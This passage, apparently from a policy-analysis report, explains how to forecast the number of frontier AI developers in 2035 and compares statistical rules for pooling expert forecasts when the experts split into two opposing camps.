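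The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave probabilities of 60 percent for cybersecurity, 65 percent for autonomy and 30 percent for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three ratings rose. These forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50 percent on every question would have scored. A fourth question, about persuasion, could not be resolved because OpenAI dropped that category in April 2025. A question about frontier developers in 2035 needs a backup rule from the start in case its definition stops applying, since this happened to a one-year question after only a few months.

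All of these results cover one to three years, and nearly all are about what AI can do or how much it earns. They provide very little evidence about who will be building it in ten years. The Metaculus forecast of the number of frontier labs is a closer test, but it too covered less than three years.

### An interval for 2035

The hit rates from the technology studies measure whether or when events happened, so they cannot be converted directly into a range for the number of frontier developers. The cases that involved a count are more useful, though there are only three.

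| Count | Years ahead | Forecast | Outcome | Forecast divided by outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear powers in 1970 | 7 | 10 | 6 | 1.7 |
| Nuclear powers in 1975 | 12 | 15 to 20 | 7 | 2.1 to 2.9 |
| Leading-edge chipmakers in 2018, reconstructed from trends | 16 | About 10 | 3 | About 3 |
| Frontier labs at the end of 2025 | 1 | 5.2 | About 4 | 1.3 |

A forecast of no change in the number would have been too low by a factor of 1.8 for nuclear powers in 1975, and too high by a factor of about eight for chipmakers. It would have been about right for frontier labs between April 2023 and the end of 2025.

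Forecasts made nine or more years ahead normally seem to be off by about a factor of three, so a reasonable 80 percent interval would run from a third of today's number to three times that number. That gives about two to 21 developers in 2035 under the one-year rule, by which at least seven count today, and one to nine under the five-point rule, by which three count. The factor of three is a judgment based on very few cases, and the example of the chipmakers shows that a larger change is possible.

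All four forecasts in the table were too high, which is a reason to put somewhat more weight on the lower half of the range. The adjustment should be small, since the nuclear and chip cases stand out because so few actors were left.

The interval is wide but still informative. If the forecaster's uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, centered on seven developers, she should give about a 21 percent chance to three or fewer and about an 8 percent chance to 24 or more. The remaining 71 percent falls between the two outcomes that CFR described. A respondent who is 90 percent sure of either "two to three" or "dozens" would need strong evidence that this case is easier to forecast than the earlier ones. Kahn and Wiener were about that sure of predictions that came true less than half the time.

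## Combining forecasts when experts split into two camps

CFR's respondents split 46 to 54 between expecting a few frontier developers and expecting dozens, so a single forecast from the survey has to combine two very different views. The standard rules for combining forecasts give similar results when experts roughly agree, but when experts split into two camps, the choice of rule can change even which outcome is forecast as most likely.

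This example illustrates the point with two camps the same sizes as CFR's. Everyone in a camp gives the same forecast, and the probabilities are invented because CFR didn't ask for any.

| | At most 3 actors | 4 to 11 actors | At least 12 actors | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camp A (46% of experts) | 80% | 18% | 2% | 3 |
| Camp B (54% of experts) | 2% | 18% | 80% | 24 |

### Averaging the experts' best guesses

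The simplest rule is to take the mean of everyone's best guess. If expert *i* guesses $x_i$ and has weight $w_i$, and the weights add up to one, the mean is

$$\bar{x} = \sum_i w_i x_i.$$

If everyone's best guess is the median of their camp, the mean is 0.46 × 3 + 0.54 × 24, or about 14 actors. Hardly anyone would accept this number as their forecast, because camp A gives 12 or more actors a 2 percent chance and camp B expects about 24.

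One extreme answer can also change the mean a lot. If one member of camp B answered 5,000 in a survey of 362 people, the mean would double to 28. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, reports that extreme errors are so common in experts' best guesses that the average may never stabilize. Adding more experts made such averages worse. He advises analysts to collect and combine full probability distributions instead.

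The median is the middle answer when the answers are in order. Extreme answers barely affect it, but it is unstable when two camps are almost equal in size. With 362 experts, camp B has about 195 members and camp A about 167, so the median is 24. If 13 members of camp B switch to camp A, the median stays at 24. If 14 switch, the camps are tied and the median is 13.5, and if 15 switch, it is 3. Those 15 switches would move the mean only from 14.3 to 13.4.

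### Linear and logarithmic pools

A linear pool is a weighted average of the experts' probabilities. If $p_i(k)$ is the probability that expert *i* gives to outcome *k*, the pool gives

$$P(k) = \sum_i w_i\, p_i(k).$$

The pooled probability of at most three actors is 0.46 × 0.80 + 0.54 × 0.02, or about 38 percent. The pool gives 18 percent to 4 to 11 actors and 44 percent to 12 or more. It keeps both peaks and changes gradually, so if 15 people moved from camp B to camp A, the 44 percent would fall to 41. But the pool's own median is misleading because it falls between 4 and 11 actors, the least likely of the three ranges. The cumulative probability is 38 percent at three actors and passes 50 percent before reaching 56 percent at 11.

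A logarithmic pool multiplies the probabilities instead, using the weights as exponents, and then rescales the results to add up to one:

$$P(k) = \frac{\prod_i p_i(k)^{w_i}}{\sum_j \prod_i p_i(j)^{w_i}}.$$

Before rescaling, "at most three actors" gets 0.80<sup>0.46</sup> × 0.02<sup>0.54</sup>, or about 0.109. The middle range gets 0.180 and "at least 12 actors" gets 0.147. Dividing each by their total of 0.436 gives about 25, 41 and 34 percent. The middle range is now the most likely outcome, although neither camp gave it more than 18 percent. This happens because a logarithmic pool favors outcomes that nobody considers very unlikely, and each camp has almost ruled out the other's favorite.

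| Rule | At most 3 | 4 to 11 | At least 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 38% | 18% | 44% |
| Logarithmic pool | 25% | 41% | 34% |
| Median of the probabilities | 2% | 18% | 80% |

The last row is simply camp B's forecast, because camp B has the majority.

Logarithmic pools are very sensitive to small probabilities. If camp A lowered its probability of at least 12 actors from 2 percent to 0.1 percent and moved the difference to the middle range, the logarithmic pool's probability of at least 12 actors would fall from 34 to 11 percent. The linear pool would still give it 43 percent. If even one expert gives an outcome zero probability, the logarithmic pool does too.

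The logarithmic pool's result also depends on how the question divides up the outcomes. If the only options had been "fewer than 12 actors" and "at least 12," the pool would have given "at least 12" a 26 percent chance instead of 34. A linear pool gives 44 percent either way.

In return, logarithmic pools handle new evidence consistently. Suppose that everyone learns a fact that is $L(k)$ times as likely under outcome *k* as under some reference outcome. Each expert multiplies $p_i(k)$ by $L(k)$ and rescales. Because the weights add up to one,

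$$\prod_i \bigl(L(k)\,p_i(k)\bigr)^{w_i} = L(k)\prod_i p_i(k)^{w_i},$$

so it makes no difference whether the experts update before the pooling or the analyst updates the pooled forecast afterward. With a linear pool of fixed weights, the order usually matters.

### Averaging quantiles

Experts often give percentiles instead of probabilities, and analysts may then average the percentiles directly. If $Q_i(u)$ is the number that expert *i* expects the outcome to stay at or below with probability *u*, the combined quantile is

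$$Q(u) = \sum_i w_i\, Q_i(u).$$

Suppose camp A's 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles are 2, 3 and 6 actors, and camp B's are 8, 24 and 60. Averaging the percentiles gives a combined forecast of 5, 13.5 and 33, which puts the chance of three or fewer actors below 10 percent. A linear pool, which averages the camps' probabilities instead, puts that chance at 25 percent or more, because camp A has half the weight and considers the outcome at least 50 percent likely.

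Quantile averaging ignores how far apart the camps are when it sets the width of the combined forecast. Suppose camp A were certain of three actors and camp B of 24. Every quantile would then average to about 14, and the combined forecast would be *certain* of a number that both camps had ruled out. In a linear pool, disagreement adds to the uncertainty. If the camps have means $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ and variances $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$, and *w* is camp A's weight, the pool's variance is

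$$w\sigma_A^2 + (1-w)\sigma_B^2 + w(1-w)(\mu_A-\mu_B)^2.$$

With two certain camps, the last term alone gives a standard deviation of about 10.5 actors.

Researchers disagree about whether averaging probabilities or quantiles is more accurate. In *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* (2013), Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler show that both averages have the same mean but the quantile average is always narrower. It also did better on economists' forecasts of US growth and inflation in the Survey of Professional Forecasters. In *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* (2022), Cooke got the opposite result from 49 expert studies. At the 5 percent level, he rejected the hypothesis of good calibration for quantile averages in 28 studies and for equally weighted probability averages in two.

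Both results may be right for their own data. Economists who forecast next year's inflation use the same statistics and mostly give overlapping ranges, while some of the experts in Cooke's studies gave ranges that did not overlap. CFR's camps look more like those experts. *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023) suggests testing both averages on data from the application at hand, but nobody has a record of past ten-year forecasts of AI concentration to test them on. Cooke thinks quantile averaging is appropriate for a different task, interpolation, such as estimating one expert's forecast for 2032 from that expert's forecasts for 2030 and 2035.

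### Why averages of good forecasts are too cautious

Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) prove in *Combining probability forecasts* that if perfectly calibrated forecasters give different forecasts, any weighted average of their probabilities (a linear pool) is not calibrated. It is underconfident, meaning that its probabilities are not extreme enough.

For example, two experts are estimating the chance that a new government AI project will succeed. Both initially consider every success rate from 0 to 100 percent equally likely, and each then learns about two past projects that succeeded. Under these assumptions, the right forecast after *s* successes in *n* projects is $(s+1)/(n+2)$, so each expert says 75 percent. If they know about four different projects between them, someone with all the information would say 5/6, or 83 percent. Averaging their forecasts still gives 75 percent because it ignores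 that each expert has evidence the other lacks. If both experts know about the same two projects, 75 percent is correct.

Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, extend the result to forecasts of quantities, such as the number of developers, and show that a linear pool of different, calibrated forecasts is always too wide. They add that linear pools still work well in practice because individual forecasts are often too narrow, and the extra width corrects for this. Cooke's data support this explanation. Only 140 of the 530 experts in his studies were consistent with good calibration at the 5 percent level, but the equally weighted pool passed in 47 of the 49 studies.

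Differences in how well calibrated experts are help explain the conflicting advice about diverse panels. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of 50 years of research, warns that seeking diverse forecasters can make a pooled probability forecast less confident than it should be. This warning applies to forecasters who are already well calibrated. Cooke's 2026 paper finds that diversity improves calibration when experts give probabilities, but most of the experts in his studies were not well calibrated.

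If CFR's camps are anything like camps A and B, they are unlikely to be well calibrated either. If A and B disagreed this much on many similar questions, at most one could be calibrated, since the same outcome can't happen both 80 percent and 2 percent of the time. A linear pool may therefore be about as wide as it should be. Ranjan and Gneiting correct underconfidence by fitting a curve to past forecasts and outcomes, which again don't exist for this question.

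### Choosing a rule by the reason for the disagreement

The logarithmic pool makes the most sense if the camps have separate evidence. Suppose camp A knows facts about training costs that nearly rule out dozens of developers, and camp B knows facts about copying that nearly rule out two or three. Someone who knew both should expect a number in between. If the evidence is independent and the three ranges were equally likely beforehand, the right forecast comes from multiplying the two camps' probabilities for each range and rescaling the results to total 100 percent. That gives 25, 50 and 25 percent, fairly close to the logarithmic pool's result.

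CFR's respondents are unlikely to have had separate evidence of this kind, since the growth in training costs and the fall in the cost of matching older models are both well known. Many people in each camp probably knew about both trends and disagreed about which would matter more.

If the camps have rival models of the world and one of them is roughly right, the linear pool is the correct rule. It follows from the ordinary rule for adding up probabilities:

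$$P(k) = P(\text{A's model is right})\,p_A(k) + P(\text{B's model is right})\,p_B(k).$$

A compromise between the two camps' forecasts would be a mistake here, because neither model predicts a middle outcome. But the pool must weight each model by the probability that it is right, and a camp's share of the respondents is a poor substitute for that probability. If CFR's oldest respondents had not replied, camp A's weight would be about 0.57, and the pool would change from 38, 18 and 44 percent to 46, 18 and 36 percent without any new evidence about AI. Weights based on how well experts answer test questions, as in Cooke's classical model, would be better.

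The median is a good way to combine forecasts when experts have the same evidence and differ only through random error. But such errors would normally produce a single peak around the common view, and CFR's answers have two peaks.

No pooling rule can help if the camps understood the question differently. If camp A counted developers within three months of the leader and camp B counted those within a year, their forecasts of 3 and 24 could both be right, and the average of 14 would be wrong for both questions. The only remedy is to clarify the question and ask both camps again.

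### Extremizing

Forecasters often correct an underconfident average by pushing it toward 0 or 1, which is known as extremizing. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, use the formula

$$t(p) = \frac{p^a}{p^a + (1-p)^a}.$$

With *a* = 2.5, the value in their illustration, an average of 60 percent becomes 73 percent. They give two reasons for this adjustment. The first is that errors near the ends of the scale are lopsided. If the right answer is 99 percent, a forecaster can be much too low but hardly too high, so the average comes out too low. The second is that sensible people give forecasts closer to 50 percent when they know they lack information. If every forecaster says 60 percent based on different information, someone who knew all of it could be much more confident.

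Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, average the logarithms of the odds and multiply the result by *a*:

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = a \sum_i w_i \ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}.$$

In a test on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 experts, the method did better than several widely used rules for combining forecasts. That is strong evidence in its favor for questions of that kind.

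The formula can give absurd results when experts split into two opposed camps. With *a* = 2.5, it gives a 7 percent chance of at least 12 actors, although 54 percent of the experts put that chance at 80 percent. Applied separately to "at most three", it gives about 2.5 percent. That leaves about 91 percent for the middle range, to which every expert gave 18 percent.

This happens because the method treats the two camps as noisy estimates of a single value near the middle. But members of camp B already give 80 percent to one outcome and 2 percent to another, so they are not hedging for lack of information. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) shows that extremizing should be weaker when experts share information, and that the average should sometimes be made *less* extreme. Baron and colleagues also found cases that needed this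 reverse correction, presumably because the original judgments were too extreme.

It is also unclear whether extremizing should raise or lower the pooled forecast. Lichtendahl and colleagues measure extremeness from the prior, the probability that everyone would accept before seeing any evidence. In Phoenix, where it rains on about one day in ten, a 40 percent forecast of rain is more extreme than a 30 percent forecast, although it is closer to 50. If the three ranges are equally likely beforehand, the prior for at least 12 actors is 33 percent, so extremizing should raise the linear pool's 44 percent. The formula used by Baron and colleagues measures extremeness from 50 percent and would lower the forecast to 36 percent.

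### The surprisingly popular answer

Averaging forecasts favors the larger camp, even when the smaller one is right. In 2017, Prelec, Seung and McCoy proposed a way to detect such cases. They ask each person for an answer and for a prediction of the share of others who will give each answer, then choose the answer that is more common than people predicted.

*Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) explains the method with the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people say yes because Philadelphia is a large, famous city, but the capital is Harrisburg. Suppose 90 percent of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and 65 percent would say yes if it weren't. People who are unsure whether it is the capital will predict a share between 65 and 90 percent. The actual share is 65 percent, which is lower than the average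 prediction, so "no" is more popular than predicted and the method correctly selects it.

The same argument works whenever there are two possible worlds and people know how common each answer would be in each of them. It needs very little extra data. For example, CFR could have asked, "What percentage of respondents will place themselves on the diffused side?" If the average prediction had been 62 percent, the actual 54 percent would have been lower than predicted, and the method's answer would have been concentration.

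But that choice would deserve little trust. The minority in the Philadelphia example knows a fact that the majority doesn't, whereas nobody yet knows what the world will look like in 2035. Respondents would also need to agree on how foreign-policy experts would answer if the world were heading for concentration, and how they would answer if it were heading for diffusion. People with rival models would not agree on this, and people who read the slider differently would be predicting answers to different questions. The method also selects an answer without giving its probability. The predictions would still be worth collecting, because they would show whether each camp knew how many people disagreed with it.

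### Testing for two peaks

The choice of rule matters most when there really are two camps, so an analyst should check this before pooling. A histogram can be misleading, because random variation produces bumps even in a sample from a single-peaked distribution. Hartigan and Hartigan published a standard test for this, the dip test, in 1985. If $F_n(x)$ is the share of answers at or below *x*, the test finds the single-peaked distribution *G* that comes closest to it and measures the largest remaining gap:

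$$D = \min_G \max_x \bigl|F_n(x) - G(x)\bigr|.$$

The analyst then draws many samples of the same size from a uniform distribution, the least peaked of all single-peaked distributions, and calculates *D* for each. If fewer than 5 percent of these samples have a *D* at least as large as that of the real data, the analyst usually concludes that the data have more than one peak.

Brandt and Segal call the capability answers bimodal but report no test. Their published figures still strongly support the claim. If the distribution had a single peak, answers could not be denser both below 40 and above 60 than they are in between. The middle range holds 10 percent of the answers and each outer range is twice as wide, so at least one outer range would hold no more than 20 percent. Both hold at least 36 percent. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because an even spread would put about 20 percent of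 362 answers in the middle, give or take four percentage points. CFR has all the individual scores and could run the full test in minutes.

Another approach is to check whether two bell curves fit the data better than one. This can find two groups where there is only one. *Handicap principle implies emergence of dimorphic mating displays* (2015), a study of animal ornaments, notes that a single lopsided group usually looks like two bell curves. CFR's governance answers, which have one cluster with a tail toward coherence, could easily produce this mistake. The dip test avoids this mistake but can miss real groups. In *Modeling the Metallicity Distribution of Globular Clusters* (2010), the dip test gave 90 percent confidence that a set of star clusters in our galaxy had two peaks, while fitting bell curves gave more than 99.8 percent.

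No test of the scores alone can show why there are two peaks, because either experts with rival models or a badly labeled slider could produce exactly the same data.

### Reporting the disagreement

A survey with two camps should publish the linear pool, the size of each camp and each camp's own forecast. Readers can then see that the camps agree on 18 percent for the middle range, while the 44 percent for at least 12 actors is an average of 2 and 80 percent. They can also recalculate the pool with their own weights.

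Conditional forecasts would also show why the camps disagree. Each camp would give one forecast assuming a disputed premise is true and another assuming it is false. One such premise is that the cost of training a frontier model will keep rising faster than the industry's revenue until 2035. The invented forecasts below add up to the same totals as before.

| | Camp A | Camp B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that costs keep outgrowing revenue | 95% | 5% |
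| **If they do:** at most 3 actors | 83% | 40% |
| 4 to 11 | 17% | 37% |
| At least 12 | under 1% | 23% |
| **If they don't:** at most 3 actors | 23% | under 1% |
| 4 to 11 | 37% | 17% |
| At least 12 | 40% | 83% |

For example, camp A's overall chance of at most three actors is 0.95 × 83 + 0.05 × 23, or 80 percent. The camps are 78 points apart on this outcome, but they would be 43 points apart if both accepted that costs would keep outgrowing revenue. Disagreement about that premise therefore accounts for almost half of the gap, and the rest comes from different views about what rising costs would do.

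Readers can also use their own probability for the premise that costs will keep outgrowing revenue. With the original camp weights, the pooled chance of at most three actors is about 60 percent if the premise holds and 11 percent if it doesn't. A reader who gives the premise a 60 percent chance gets 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 11, or about 40 percent. The same calculation gives 27 percent for four to 11 actors and 33 percent for at least 12.

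Keeping the camp weights fixed is a simplification, because the premise is also a test of the camps. If costs did keep outgrowing revenue, camp A would have been right about something that camp B considered very unlikely. Someone who started with a 46 percent chance that camp A's model was right should then raise it to

$$\frac{0.46 \times 0.95}{0.46 \times 0.95 + 0.54 \times 0.05} \approx 0.94.$$

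The pooled chance of at most three actors would then be about 81 percent instead of 60. Such a large shift is reasonable only if the camps' stated probabilities can be trusted. Survey organizers should therefore say whether their conditional forecasts keep the weights fixed.

Conditional questions take time, and the chosen premise may explain little of the disagreement. In the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration on AI risk, the best early test would have closed only about one point of a 23-point gap. Such a result is still useful because it shows that news about the premise is unlikely to settle the argument.

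### When a decision needs one forecast

Even when experts split into two camps, an agency needs a single probability to act on. Suppose it has to decide now whether to prepare a licensing system for many developers, and it considers this worthwhile if the chance of at least 12 actors is above a threshold of 40 percent. Baron and colleagues argue that, when forecasters don't know which thresholds people will use, the forecast with the best expected Brier score is also the most useful for decisions.

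The Brier score gives another reason to pool forecasts. For a question with several possible outcomes, it is the sum of the squared errors across outcomes, and lower is better.

| Forecast | Score if at most 3 | If 4 to 11 | If at least 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camp A | 0.07 | 1.31 | 1.63 |
| Camp B | 1.63 | 1.31 | 0.07 |
| Linear pool | 0.61 | 1.01 | 0.49 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.67 |

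Whatever the outcome, the linear pool beats the weighted average of the two camps' scores by 0.30. This advantage depends only on how far apart the camps are, and it grows as they disagree more. Someone who can't tell which camp is right therefore does better on average with the pool than by picking a camp at random in proportion to its size.

There are good reasons to calculate a pooled *probability*, but they don't justify reporting a single number of developers. An agency that planned for 14 developers would have too many inspectors if there turned out to be three and too few if there were 24. The best single number also depends on how much harm errors of different sizes do. The mean is best if the harm grows with the square of the error, and the median if it grows in proportion to the error.

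A pooled probability also looks more objective than it is. The linear pool's 44 percent is above the agency's threshold and the logarithmic pool's 34 percent is below it, so whether the agency prepares the licensing system would depend on the formula. Cooke cites work by Granger Morgan, a specialist in expert elicitation, who argues against combining experts' distributions unless a policy decision requires it. If a decision does require it, the agency should calculate the result under more than one rule. If the rules lead to different decisions, the agency has to judge whether the camps have separate evidence or rival models, which requires seeing each camp's forecast.
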